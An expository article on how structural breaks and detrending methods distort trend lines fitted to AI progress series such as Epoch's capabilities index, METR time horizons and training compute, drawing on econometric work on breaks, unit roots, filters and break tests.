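# Structural breaks and detrending in AI benchmark and compute trends

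## AI progress series and the trends fitted to them

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence fit a straight line to some measure of past progress over time and extend it. This works as long as the process that produced the past data stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that process, such as a jump in the level of the series or a change in its growth rate. Detrending subtracts the estimated trend from the series so that an analyst can study the remainder, for example to judge whether a new model is a surprise.

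A single line fitted across a break absorbs part of the change and leaves the rest in the remainder, which distorts both the forecast and the apparent surprises. This leakage is called contamination. Economists worked out most of the relevant statistics on series such as national output, but AI series are much shorter and odder.

### Three measures of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most have a short useful life, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum, and at either end the benchmark hardly separates a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI counted 41 of them in June 2026. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,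 who assume that model *m* scores on benchmark *b* according to

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

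The calculation does not use release dates, so the roughly linear rise in frontier capability that Ho and colleagues found is a result, not an assumption (later analyses put a bend in the line in 2024). The units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by Epoch AI's choice to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 or a slope of 14 points a year is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores or slopes. For example, a slope of 14 is twice as fast as a slope of 7. Each refit uses all the data, so new results can also change old scores slightly.

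The time horizon has more natural units. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a second to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. It ran each AI model about eight times per task and fitted a logistic curve for its probability of success, which falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025).

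The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

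The remaining series, training compute, measures an input to AI progress rather than ability. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). When a developer has not published the figure, outsiders often estimate it as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. For the largest GPT-2, Epoch AI multiplies 6 by 1.5 billion parameters, about 10.7 billion tokens and 20 passes through the text, which gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 20 is a compromise, since published accounts range from 12 to 100 passes. For GPT-4, the estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

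### Logarithms and doubling times

On a linear axis tall enough for GPT-4's compute, GPT-2's would sit below 0.01% of the height, and readers couldn't tell whether early growth was fast or slow. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so 1 minute and 2 minutes are as far apart as 1 hour and 2 hours.

It also straightens out a particular kind of growth. Suppose a time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T years. After t years it is

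h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/T

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. A constant doubling time on the original scale becomes a constant slope on the log scale, so a forecaster can use standard methods for straight lines.

Analysts often use natural logarithms instead, as Epoch AI does with METR's data, in which case the doubling time is ln 2, or about 0.693, divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. That corresponds to a natural-log slope of about 1.22 per year, since 0.693 / 1.22 = 0.568 years, or 207 days. At that slope, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

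Errors in these two series are also more symmetrical on the log scale. The interval for GPT-4's compute is lopsided in FLOP but close to symmetrical in ratios, since its lower end is the central estimate divided by about 2.6 and its upper end is the central estimate multiplied by about 2.1.

ECI needs no logarithm because its scale already works roughly like one. In the formula above, adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the odds on any given benchmark (the score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by a fixed factor. ECI's zero is also arbitrary, so the logarithm of a score would depend on where the zero was set. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² (the share of variation that the fit explains) of 0.85. When ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the horizon.

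The meaning of a straight line on either chart still depends on what the axis measures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes people. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. They do not dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially. But between 2 and 30 minutes, a model's horizon can grow quickly without a matching gain in ability, which could look like a burst of progress on a chart.

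### The line and what it leaves over

The basic model for all three series is

y_i = a + b × t_i + e_i

where y_i is the ECI score of model i, or the logarithm of its horizon or compute, and t_i is its release date. The intercept a is the height of the line at time zero, b is the slope, and e_i is the residual, the vertical distance from the point to the line. Ordinary least squares chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.

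If scores are 10, 12 and 17 in years 0, 1 and 2, a line through the first two points misses the third by 3, so its squared residuals sum to 9. A line through the first and last points misses the middle one by 1.5, for a sum of 2.25. The least-squares line, 9.5 + 3.5t, passes through none of the points but has the smallest sum, 1.5. Squaring makes one residual of 3 add as much to the sum as nine residuals of 1. On a log scale, residuals measure ratios, so a prediction of double the actual value adds as much to the sum as a prediction of half the actual value.

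The fitted line represents the trend, the part of the series that the analyst assumes will persist and uses to forecast. The remainder after detrending is the cycle, which the analyst assumes will fade. Neither part is labelled in the data, so the split depends on these assumptions. A shock is an unforecast change in the series that may fade or last. The two basic types of structural break are a level shift, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope, and a slope change, which alters the rate of growth.

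All the invented series below share an underlying trend of 2 points a year, at least to begin with.

| Invented series | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Trend plus cycle | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 22 |
| Shock of 4 in year 3, halving each year | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 22.5 |
| Level shift of 4 in year 3 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
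| Slope change from 2 to 4 after year 3 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

The fading shock and the level shift give identical numbers up to year 3, so no statistical method could tell them apart without later observations. If the scores were base-2 logarithms of a time horizon, a level shift of 1 would mean one extra doubling, after which the horizon would keep doubling at the old pace. A slope change would mean a new doubling time.

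### After one good year

Those two rows also show the difference between two standard kinds of series. Suppose the score was due to reach 16 in year 3 and reached 20. A trend-stationary series returns to its fixed line after such a shock. One simple version is

y_t = a + b × t + u_t, with u_t = ρ × u_(t−1) + ε_t

where ε_t is the new shock in year t and ρ, a number between −1 and 1, is the share of last year's deviation that survives. In the table ρ is one half, so the extra 4 points have shrunk to half a point by year 6.

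If ρ equals 1, nothing fades. The series then has a unit root, and the formula reduces to

y_t = y_(t−1) + b + ε_t

which statisticians call a random walk with drift. Each year adds the usual 2 points plus a new shock to wherever the series happened to be. After the good year the forecast for year 6 is 20 + 3 × 2 = 26, against 22.5 in the trend-stationary case.

In a trend-stationary series, the uncertainty from future shocks levels off as the forecast extends further ahead, because the effect of each shock fades. In a unit-root series, shocks accumulate, so the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. Breaks are also harder to identify in a unit-root series, because every shock permanently shifts the level, and a large shift need not mean that the process has changed.

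Either behaviour is plausible for AI. A lab might release a model well above the trend because it made an advance shortly before its rivals would have, and later releases would then return to the old trend. Or the model might contain a technique that every later model builds on, and the series would continue from the higher level.

### How AI series differ from economic ones

AI trends are usually fitted to 10 to 20 points, whereas forty years of quarterly economic data give 160 observations at equal intervals. Epoch AI's study of ECI from December 2021 to December 2025 covered 149 models, but only 17 of them went into the trend line. METR (2026) lists 11 state-of-the-art models for the larger task suite that METR adopted in January 2026.

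So few points remain because forecasters mostly care about the best available model, and so they fit the line to a frontier series, which keeps only the models that beat every earlier one. It is a running maximum. If successive releases score 126, 122, 128, 125 and 130, the frontier series is 126, 128, 130. Such a series cannot fall. In economic data a bad year shows up as a dip, whereas here it shows up as a gap with no points in it. (Picking out record scores also tends to pick out lucky ones.)

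The time between successive frontier models varies widely. In the ECI data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the next frontier model after GPT-4 (March 2023) was Claude 3 Opus, which came nearly a year later and scored 0.3 points higher. Two years after GPT-4, o3 followed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 16 days and scored 2.4 points higher. Methods that use last quarter's value do not carry over directly to data where the last value may be two weeks or eleven months old. Recording the current maximum every month would make the spacing even, but most of the added entries would repeat an old measurement and add no information.

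Measurement error is also large relative to the movements under study. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus, so it is uncertain whether the later model belongs in the frontier series. METR estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729. The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, is about 12 hours, and *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper bound on its ability. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

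Some of this error matters less for the trend than for individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in the horizon are highly correlated between models, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the sample of tasks happens to be easy, every horizon comes out too long. An error that multiplied them all by the same factor would raise the whole line on the log scale without changing its slope, which is why they trust the slope more than the horizon of any single model. But with 11 points, a couple of errors particular to individual models near the end of the series can change the slope.

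In an AI series, "cycle" usually means just the residuals around the fitted line, rather than the alternating expansions and recessions the word suggests in economics. These residuals mix real surprises, accidents of release timing and measurement error. They need not be periodic, and if they were, a dozen unevenly spaced points could hardly show it.

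## What a least-squares trend does with a shock

A structural break ends up partly in those residuals and partly in the slope. How much goes where follows from the formula for the fitted slope,

b̂ = Σ(t_i − t̄) y_i / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. Each score enters the formula multiplied by its distance from the middle of the sample, so points near the ends pull on the slope much harder than points near the centre.

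The formula is also linear in the scores, so if a series is the sum of a straight line, a break and some noise, its fitted slope is the sum of the slopes fitted to each part alone. The break's effect on the slope is therefore the slope of a line fitted to the break by itself.

### A jump in level

Assume evenly spaced points over a sample of length T, and enough of them to replace the sums with integrals. A level shift of size d at fraction q of the sample contributes 0 before time qT and d afterwards. The top of the formula is then d times the integral of (t − T/2) from qT to T, which equals dT²q(1−q)/2. The bottom is the integral of (t − T/2)² over the whole sample, or T³/12. Dividing one by the other gives

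added slope = 6q(1−q)d / T

A shift of size d halfway through a sample of length T adds 1.5d/T to the fitted slope, although the true slope never changed. Over the whole sample, the fitted line rises by an extra 1.5d. This extra rise is larger than the shift whenever the shift falls between about 21% and 79% of the way through. The effect is small near the ends of the sample. A shift 5% of the way through adds only 0.285d/T.

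Suppose a time horizon doubles every 207 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues found. Halfway through a six-year series, one model adds an extra doubling that all later models keep. The jump raises the fitted slope from 1.76 doublings a year to 2.01, which shortens the fitted doubling time to 181 days. Extending that line projects the one-off gain as if it would recur.

### A change in growth

A slope change works like a long run of tiny level shifts. If growth speeds up by g, the series gains a little extra in every short interval after the break and keeps each gain. Let m be the share of the sample that comes after the break. Adding up the contributions means integrating 6q(1−q) from 1−m to 1, and the result is

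share of g in the fitted slope = m²(3−2m)

This share is 2.8% when a tenth of the sample comes after the break, 16% when a quarter does, 50% when half does, and 84% when three quarters does.

A fitted slope responds slowly to a break because it gives recent growth little weight. The slope is a weighted average of the growth rates at every moment in the sample, with weight 6q(1−q), where q is the fraction of the sample period that has elapsed. Growth in the middle counts 1.5 times as much as it would in a plain average, because it raises the later half of the points relative to the earlier half. Growth at the very end raises only the last few points, so it counts for almost nothing. This is a problem for forecasters, who most need the recent growth rate after a break.

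Epoch AI's two-line fit to frontier ECI scores, which a later section examines, has a slope of 8.3 points a year before a break in 2024 and 15.5 after it. About 42% of the period comes after the break. With g = 7.2 and m = 0.42, the share is 0.381, and a single line would have a slope of

8.3 + 0.381 × 7.2 = 11.0 points a year

If the two-line account is right, the single line's slope of 11.0 points a year overstates the early growth rate of frontier capability by a third and understates the later rate by 29%.

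These results assume evenly spaced points, which frontier series don't have. If frontier models had arrived twice as often after the break as before it, the later points would carry more weight and the single slope would be 11.3. Having few points affects the algebra less. With n points, and T measured as n times the spacing, the exact effect of a level shift is n²/(n²−1) times the value given by the formula above, which makes it 2% larger for seven points.

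### The pattern in the residuals

The invented series in the previous section contain no noise, so any residuals around a single line come only from the shock or break. Before the shock or break, all three series grow by 2 points a year.

| Invented series | Fitted slope | Residual in year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock of 4 in year 3, halving each year | 2.20 | −0.48 | −0.68 | −0.88 | 2.93 | 0.73 | −0.46 | −1.16 |
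| Level shift of 4 in year 3 | 2.86 | 0.29 | −0.57 | −1.43 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.86 |
| Slope change from 2 to 4 after year 3 | 3.00 | 1.29 | 0.29 | −0.71 | −1.71 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 1.29 |

In the level-shift series, every point lies exactly on one of two parallel lines. Yet an analyst who looked only at the residuals would describe a slump in years 1 and 2, a boom in years 3 and 4, and a disappointing year 6. The series grew by its usual 2 points in year 6, but that year looks disappointing because the single trend line is too steep.

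The increase in slope makes the residuals form a V. Early and late scores sit above the fitted line and middle scores sit below it, so the newest model seems to beat the trend when it is exactly on the new path. A slowdown would invert the V and make the newest model look worse than the trend.

These patterns resemble a cycle because neighbouring residuals tend to share a sign, as they do in a real cycle, where a boom or recession keeps the series on one side of the trend for several periods in a row. With one break in the sample, the apparent cycle turns only once or twice, but economists often work with samples that contain only a few turns.

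The overall fit of a single line gives little indication of a break. For a noise-free series with the same ECI slopes and points spaced evenly over four years, the line's residuals are +2.9 points at the start, −3.4 at the break and +4.1 at the end. R² is still 0.98, because the upward trend accounts for most of the variation in the series. The residuals are also no larger than the measurement error in GPT-4's score.

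### When every shock lasts

A break of this kind is a rare event in a series that otherwise keeps to its line. In a unit-root series, every shock is a level shift. The formula still applies to each of them: a shock of size ε at fraction q of the sample changes the fitted slope by 6q(1−q)ε/T. Shocks of opposite sign partly cancel. If each has variance σ² and T is the number of periods, the fitted slope scatters around the true drift with variance

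6σ² / (5T)

Phillips, Wang and Zhang give the same variance for a line through the origin in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend* (2019), and credit the result to Phillips and Durlauf's *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988). This variance shrinks as the sample grows, so the fitted slope approaches the true drift. Joining the first point to the last gives a slope with a slightly lower variance, σ²/T.

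The standard error is a much bigger problem. The usual formula assumes independent residuals, but the residuals of a random walk are correlated. For a random walk with n evenly spaced points, the true variance of the slope is 1.5(n²+1)/(n+2) times the average squared standard error. With 17 points, the number in Epoch AI's ECI trend, the slope's real standard deviation is nearly five times the typical reported standard error. With 100 points it is about 12 times. These figures show how bad the problem can get and are not estimates for ECI, because a frontier series is a running maximum with measurement error, not a pure random walk.

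Such errors make time look important when it isn't. Analysts usually judge a slope by its t-ratio, the slope divided by its standard error, and call it significant if the ratio exceeds about 2 in size. With independent errors and no true trend, the ratio passes that threshold about one time in 20. For a random walk without drift, it does so roughly two times in three with 17 points and seven times in eight with 100.

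More data makes the false alarms more frequent. Summarizing the 1988 results in *Fractional Integration Versus Trend Stationarity in Time Series Analysis*, Marmol (1997) explains that the t-ratio grows in proportion to the square root of the sample size. R² does not converge to a fixed number as the series gets longer.

Standard errors that allow for correlated residuals help, but they can still lead an analyst to find trends that aren't there. Phillips, Wang and Zhang simulated 10,000 driftless random walks of 200 observations each and regressed them on time. Using one such correction with the usual 5% cut-off, they found a trend in more than 75% of the series at every setting they tried. The correction works in large samples if the analyst replaces the usual cut-off with one derived for this situation.

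Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, measured how well a time trend appears to fit a series that has none. Regressing a driftless random walk on time gives an R² of around 0.44, whatever the series length T. The residuals have only about 14% as much variation as the original series. That figure is consistent with measuring the original variation from the starting point, which gives an expected ratio of 2/15, or 13%, for a long series. R² instead measures variation around the sample average, of which the trend leaves 56% unexplained. If the random walk has drift, R² approaches 1 as the series lengthens, because the variation due to the drift grows with T² and the variation due to shocks only with T.

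They also tried the Cochrane–Orcutt correction, which estimates how much of each residual carries over to the next period and removes that part before refitting. It only partly reduced the bias towards finding a trend. When they detrended pairs of unrelated random walks, the residuals of one correlated with the residuals of the other. An analyst who detrends training compute and benchmark scores separately could likewise find a spurious correlation between unusually large training runs and unusually good models.

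### Cycles made by detrending

Ord, Hayya and Chan (1977) proved in *A Note on Trend Removal Methods* that the residuals from a random walk also have large positive autocorrelations at the first few lags, so each residual closely resembles the ones just before it. The residuals have stronger slow movements and weaker fast ones than pure noise.

Nelson and Kang (1979), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, pointed out that Ord and colleagues had also shown that the expected autocorrelations die away more slowly in a longer sample. The length of a real cycle would not depend on how many years of data were collected.

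Nelson and Kang (1981) found that the strongest cycle in the residuals has a period of 0.83 times the sample length. Forty years of data would therefore tend to show a 33-year cycle, and a four-year AI series would tend to show one of about 3 years and 4 months. If the analyst detrended only the second half of either series, the cycle would be half as long. This is because a random walk looks statistically the same at any scale, so a line fitted to any stretch of it leaves the same kind of swing. Their simulations suggested that correlation between successive changes in the original series has little effect on this result.

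Phillips and Durlauf found that standard F tests and Hausman tests are poor at distinguishing a series with a fixed trend from a random walk. An F test checks whether adding a variable improves the fit by more than chance would, and a Hausman test checks whether two estimates that should agree do. The Durbin–Watson statistic is much more informative. It is the sum of squared changes between neighbouring residuals, divided by the sum of squared residuals. Independent residuals give a value near 2. For a detrended random walk, the value falls towards zero as the sample grows, and is around 0.15 with 100 points.

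A low Durbin–Watson value shows that the line is the wrong model but not why, since an ignored break can lower it too. In the table above, the value is 0.81 for the slope-change residuals. It is 1.98 for the level-shift residuals, almost exactly what independent noise would give, because the one big jump between years 2 and 3 offsets the smooth drift elsewhere. With so few points, a value near 2 is weak evidence that the line is the right model. The next two sections cover tests built for breaks and for unit roots, which do better.

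### How other methods divide the same shock

Least squares is only one way to separate trend from cycle. Economists have several others, and each treats the jump of 4 points differently.

The simplest alternative is to take first differences, the changes from one period to the next, and subtract their average. If the normal growth rate is known, a level shift of 4 produces a single residual of 4. If the analyst has to estimate that rate from the sample, a jump of size d adds d/T to the estimate wherever it occurs, less than the 1.5d/T that a mid-sample jump adds to a least-squares slope. When the slope changes, the average includes a share m of the change, where m is the fraction of the sample after the break. If that fraction is 10%, the average includes 10% of the change, compared with 2.8% for a least-squares slope.

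Differencing adds noise. Ord and colleagues showed that differencing a straight line plus independent errors leaves residuals with a first-lag autocorrelation of −0.50. Each error enters two neighbouring differences with opposite signs, so a high difference tends to be followed by a low one. Irregular release dates make the noise worse in AI data. A gain of 2 ECI points between models released two weeks apart would annualise to 52 points.

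The Beveridge–Nelson decomposition, from 1981, defines the trend as the level the series is expected to reach once short-run effects have played out, after allowing for normal growth. The analyst first estimates how growth in one period affects growth in the next. If there is no effect, the whole jump of 4 goes into the trend and the cycle is zero. If a quarter of any excess growth carries over to the next period, a jump of 4 should lead to further gains of 1, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 5.33. The trend then rises immediately by 5.33 and the cycle is −1.33, which puts the series below trend despite the jump. Estimates of this kind produce a volatile trend and a small cycle.

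Unobserved-components models give the trend and the cycle separate shocks and estimate the variance of each. Suppose the two variances are equal, the cycle is pure noise and the trend before the jump is known. The best first estimate then splits the 4-point jump evenly between the trend and the cycle. If the series stays 4 points above its old path, the part assigned to the trend rises from 2 points to 3.2 after one more period and 3.7 after two. The split depends on the two variances, which are hard to estimate precisely from a short series.

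The Hodrick–Prescott (HP) filter, which macroeconomists use more than any other method, does not assume a straight line. It picks the trend that minimises

Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ[(τ_(t+1) − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_(t−1))]²

where τ_t is the trend and λ is a penalty on changes in the trend's slope, usually 1,600 for quarterly data. With a penalty of zero, the trend would equal the data. With an enormous one, it would become the least-squares line. In between, the trend bends, but it can't jump. For a level shift in the middle of a long series, it starts rising early and crosses the halfway mark at the break, which creates a slump of nearly half the jump just before the break and a boom of the same size just after it.

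*Measuring business cycles with structural breaks and outliers* (Perron and Wada, 2016) gives an example from German output, which jumps in 1991 in the unrevised data because of reunification. The HP filter turned that jump into a deep recession shortly before 1991 and a sharp, brief expansion after it. Perron and Wada's own model put the jump into the trend. It draws most trend shocks from a low-variance distribution and occasional ones from a high-variance distribution, which allows sudden breaks without fixing their dates beforehand.

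### Hamilton's alternative and the replies

Hamilton (2018), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, also argued that the HP filter creates patterns with no basis in the process behind the data, and that its values at the end of a sample behave very differently from those in the middle. He found that estimating the penalty from the data typically gives a value far below 1,600.

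Hamilton's replacement regresses the value at date t + h on the four most recent values known at date t. The prediction is the trend, and the prediction error is the cycle. For quarterly data, h is usually 8, or two years. On a random walk, the method comes close to subtracting both the value h periods earlier and the normal growth since then. The entire jump of 4 therefore counts as cycle for h periods, then moves into the trend all at once.

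Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter: comment*, objected that this method shares the faults Hamilton found in the HP filter. It also produces a predictable cycle when applied to a random walk, because neighbouring values of the cycle share most of their shocks. With h = 8, each value is the sum of the last eight shocks and shares seven of them with its neighbour, which gives a correlation of 0.875. Moura adds that the trend lags the data by construction and that the choice of h is partly arbitrary, with larger values giving more volatile and persistent cycles.

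*An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data* (Hodrick, 2020) compares Hamilton's method with the older HP filter, which is partly named after Hodrick, on artificial series designed to resemble US output. Hamilton's method came closer to the truth for simple series such as a random walk, while the HP filter did better on more complex series with a slowly changing trend and a distinct cycle. The better choice therefore depends on the kind of trend the data contain, which is what the analyst is trying to learn.

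Frontier AI series are usually too short for Hamilton's regression to be a practical option. With h = 8 and four earlier values as predictors, the regression gives no result for the first 11 observations, so a series of 17 points would leave only six from which to estimate five coefficients.

The table shows how each method handles a lasting jump when the normal growth rate is known. Only the least-squares row uses the seven-year sample and estimates the slope from it.

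| Method | Cycle when the jump occurs | Cycle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | +1.71, after −1.43 the year before | Falls to −0.86 by year 6 |
| First differences | +4 | 0 |
| Beveridge–Nelson, no carry-over in growth | 0 | 0 |
| Beveridge–Nelson, a quarter of excess growth carries over | −1.33 | 0 |
| Unobserved components, equal variances | +2 | +0.8, then +0.3 |
| HP filter, long sample | Just under +2, after just under −2 | Fades gradually |
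| Hamilton's regression, random walk | +4 | +4 until h periods have passed, then 0 |

### Putting the break into the trend

Disagreements like these are common in research on US output. Perron and Wada (2009), in *Let's take a break*, noted that the standard methods gave very different cycles for real GDP, most of which looked little like the official US recession dates. Several methods attributed most of the movement to the trend and left hardly any cycle.

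Perron and Wada concluded that the methods had given different cycles only because the usual models did not allow the trend's slope to change, even though growth slowed abruptly around 1973. Once the models allowed for this change, all the methods gave the same cycle. The trend was two straight lines, apart from some movement in the few periods around 1973. The cycle was larger than earlier work had reported and agreed well with the official recession dates.

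The invented slope-change series suggests how leaving out one break could distort the estimated trend so much. Its yearly changes are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, which differ from their average of 3 by −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, so below-average growth seems to lead to more below-average growth. Fitting a Beveridge–Nelson model to these changes would produce a strong estimated carry-over and assign more than the whole of each new shock to the trend. Ordinary booms and recessions would then count as permanent changes in the economy's path, even though the only permanent change was in slope.

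Luo and Startz (2014) found the evidence less clear. In *Is it one break or ongoing permanent shocks that explains U.S. real GDP?*, they estimated a separate model for each quarter in which a break could have occurred, then averaged the models, weighting each by how well the data supported it. Allowing for a break greatly reduced the estimated variance of the trend, but they placed the break around the start of 2006, not in 1973, and concluded that the data could not definitively settle the question. Perron and Wada's 2016 paper describes this result as confirmation of theirs, which seems to overstate the agreement.

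Different samples may explain part of the gap in dates. According to *Perron and Wada(2009)*, a replication page from the software firm Estima, the 2009 paper used the same data as a 2003 study, so it could not have found a break in 2006.

*A Bayesian Model Comparison for Trend-Cycle Decompositions of Output* (Chan and Grant, 2015) compared many of the common models on quarterly US GDP. The best one had a break in growth in 2007 and random shocks to the trend that were correlated with the shocks to the cycle. This suggests that a break explains some of the permanent movement in US output, but that lasting shocks occur both before and after it.

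## Tests for a change in a trend line

A trend line with a break always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters. An analyst who allows a break, as Perron and Wada did for US output, therefore needs evidence that the break is real. The usual tests compare the improvement in fit with the improvement that noise alone would produce. They assume that the series returns to its trend after a shock. The next section covers series in which shocks last.

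### A break at a known date

The Chow test, from 1960, is for an analyst who fixed the date before looking at the scores, for example because a new training method came into use then. The analyst fits one line to all n points and records its sum of squared residuals, S₁. The next step is to fit a separate line on each side of the date and add up their squared residuals to get S₂. The test statistic, which Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, sets out for regressions in general, is

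F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

where k is the number of coefficients in each line, here 2. The top is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is an estimate of the noise variance. If there was no break, and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, F follows the standard F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

Here is an invented series with some noise in it.

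| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 14 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 26 | 28 | 34 | 36 |

Suppose the new method arrived between years 4 and 5. A single line has a slope of 2.95 and S₁ = 31.8. Separate lines have slopes of 1.8 and 3.8, with squared residuals of 7.6 and 3.6, so S₂ = 11.2. That gives

F = (20.6 / 2) / (11.2 / 6) = 5.52

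With 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, F exceeds 5.14 one time in 20 from noise alone. The p-value, the chance of an F at least this large without a break, is 0.044, so the break is just significant at the 5% level.

The two lines happen to meet at year 4, so a hinge fit, which forces them to meet, fits equally well there with three coefficients instead of four. Its F is (20.6 / 1) / (11.2 / 7) = 12.9, and the p-value falls to 0.009. The p-value is lower only because the hinge fit assumes that the level did not jump. If the level did jump, part of the jump can appear as faster growth in the hinge fit.

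A test can miss a break if it assumes the wrong date. Lecture slides from the University of Washington apply a version of the Chow test that fits a model to the early data and checks how well it forecasts the rest. On a simulated series with a shift in its mean, the statistic was significant at 9.13 when the forecast period was 100 observations, but fell to 1.06, which was not significant, when the period was 25. This is probably because the shorter forecast period left much of the data from after the shift in the sample used to fit the model.

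Constant variance is a doubtful assumption for AI series; METR's intervals, for example, get much wider for the strongest models. Hansen prefers a Wald version of the test, which can allow for unequal variances. When the variances are equal, the Wald statistic is k times F, or 11.0 in the example. The thresholds below are on the Wald scale unless marked otherwise.

### When the data choose the date

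In practice, people usually suspect a break because they have seen a bend in the chart. Calculating F for every date that leaves at least three points on each side gives

| Break after year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5.17 | 5.77 | 5.52 | 4.94 | 2.03 |

An analyst who tested five dates and picked the best would report a break after year 3 with F = 5.77 and, from the ordinary table, a p-value of 0.04. This p-value is too low because it is the chance that F reaches 5.77 at one date chosen in advance. The chance that the largest of the five statistics reaches 5.77 would be 4% if they always moved together and 20% if no two got that high at once. The real figure is between these because neighbouring dates split the data in nearly the same way.

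The sup-F test takes the largest F statistic over all possible break dates and compares it with the distribution of such a maximum. Quandt suggested this approach in 1960, according to Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. Standard theory does not give this distribution, because a break date has no meaning when there is no break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived this distribution for a wide class of models.

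The threshold depends on how much of the sample the analyst searches. Analysts trim the search by leaving out break dates very near either end, because one of the two lines would rest on a handful of points and could fit their noise. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle* command says that Andrews recommends trimming 15% from each end when the analyst has no better information.

Andrews (2003) corrects the original tables and gives 5% thresholds for a change in two coefficients. The threshold is 5.97 for a single date in the middle of the sample, 10.34 for a search over the middle 40%, 11.72 for the middle 70% and 12.80 for the middle 90%. Most of the increase comes from searching at all rather than from widening the search.

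Taking the maximum ignores the other dates, even though a real break usually raises the statistic at several neighbouring ones. Andrews and Ploberger's tests, from 1994, average the evidence instead. One takes the plain mean of the Wald statistics, W, and the other calculates

log of the average of exp(W/2)

which gives large values more weight. In the example, the plain mean corresponds to an F of 4.69 and the exponential version comes to 5.19, against a maximum F of 5.77. In theory the plain mean is best for small breaks and the exponential version for large ones.

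Casini and Perron recommend the maximum or the exponential version, citing work that found the plain mean less efficient. The evidence for trends is more mixed. Kurozumi (2014), in *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors*, simulated trending series with one break and compared tests that don't fix the number of breaks in advance. The mean version had the most power (the best chance of detecting a real break), and the maximum had less power than either the mean or the exponential version.

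### Simulated thresholds

Published thresholds assume a long series, but the analyst can instead simulate a threshold for the data at hand. Hansen's fixed-regressor bootstrap keeps the actual dates and replaces each score with normally distributed noise, scaled by the size of that point's residual. The analyst runs the whole search on this artificial series, records the largest statistic, and repeats this at least 1,000 times with new noise. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest statistic is at least as large as the real one.

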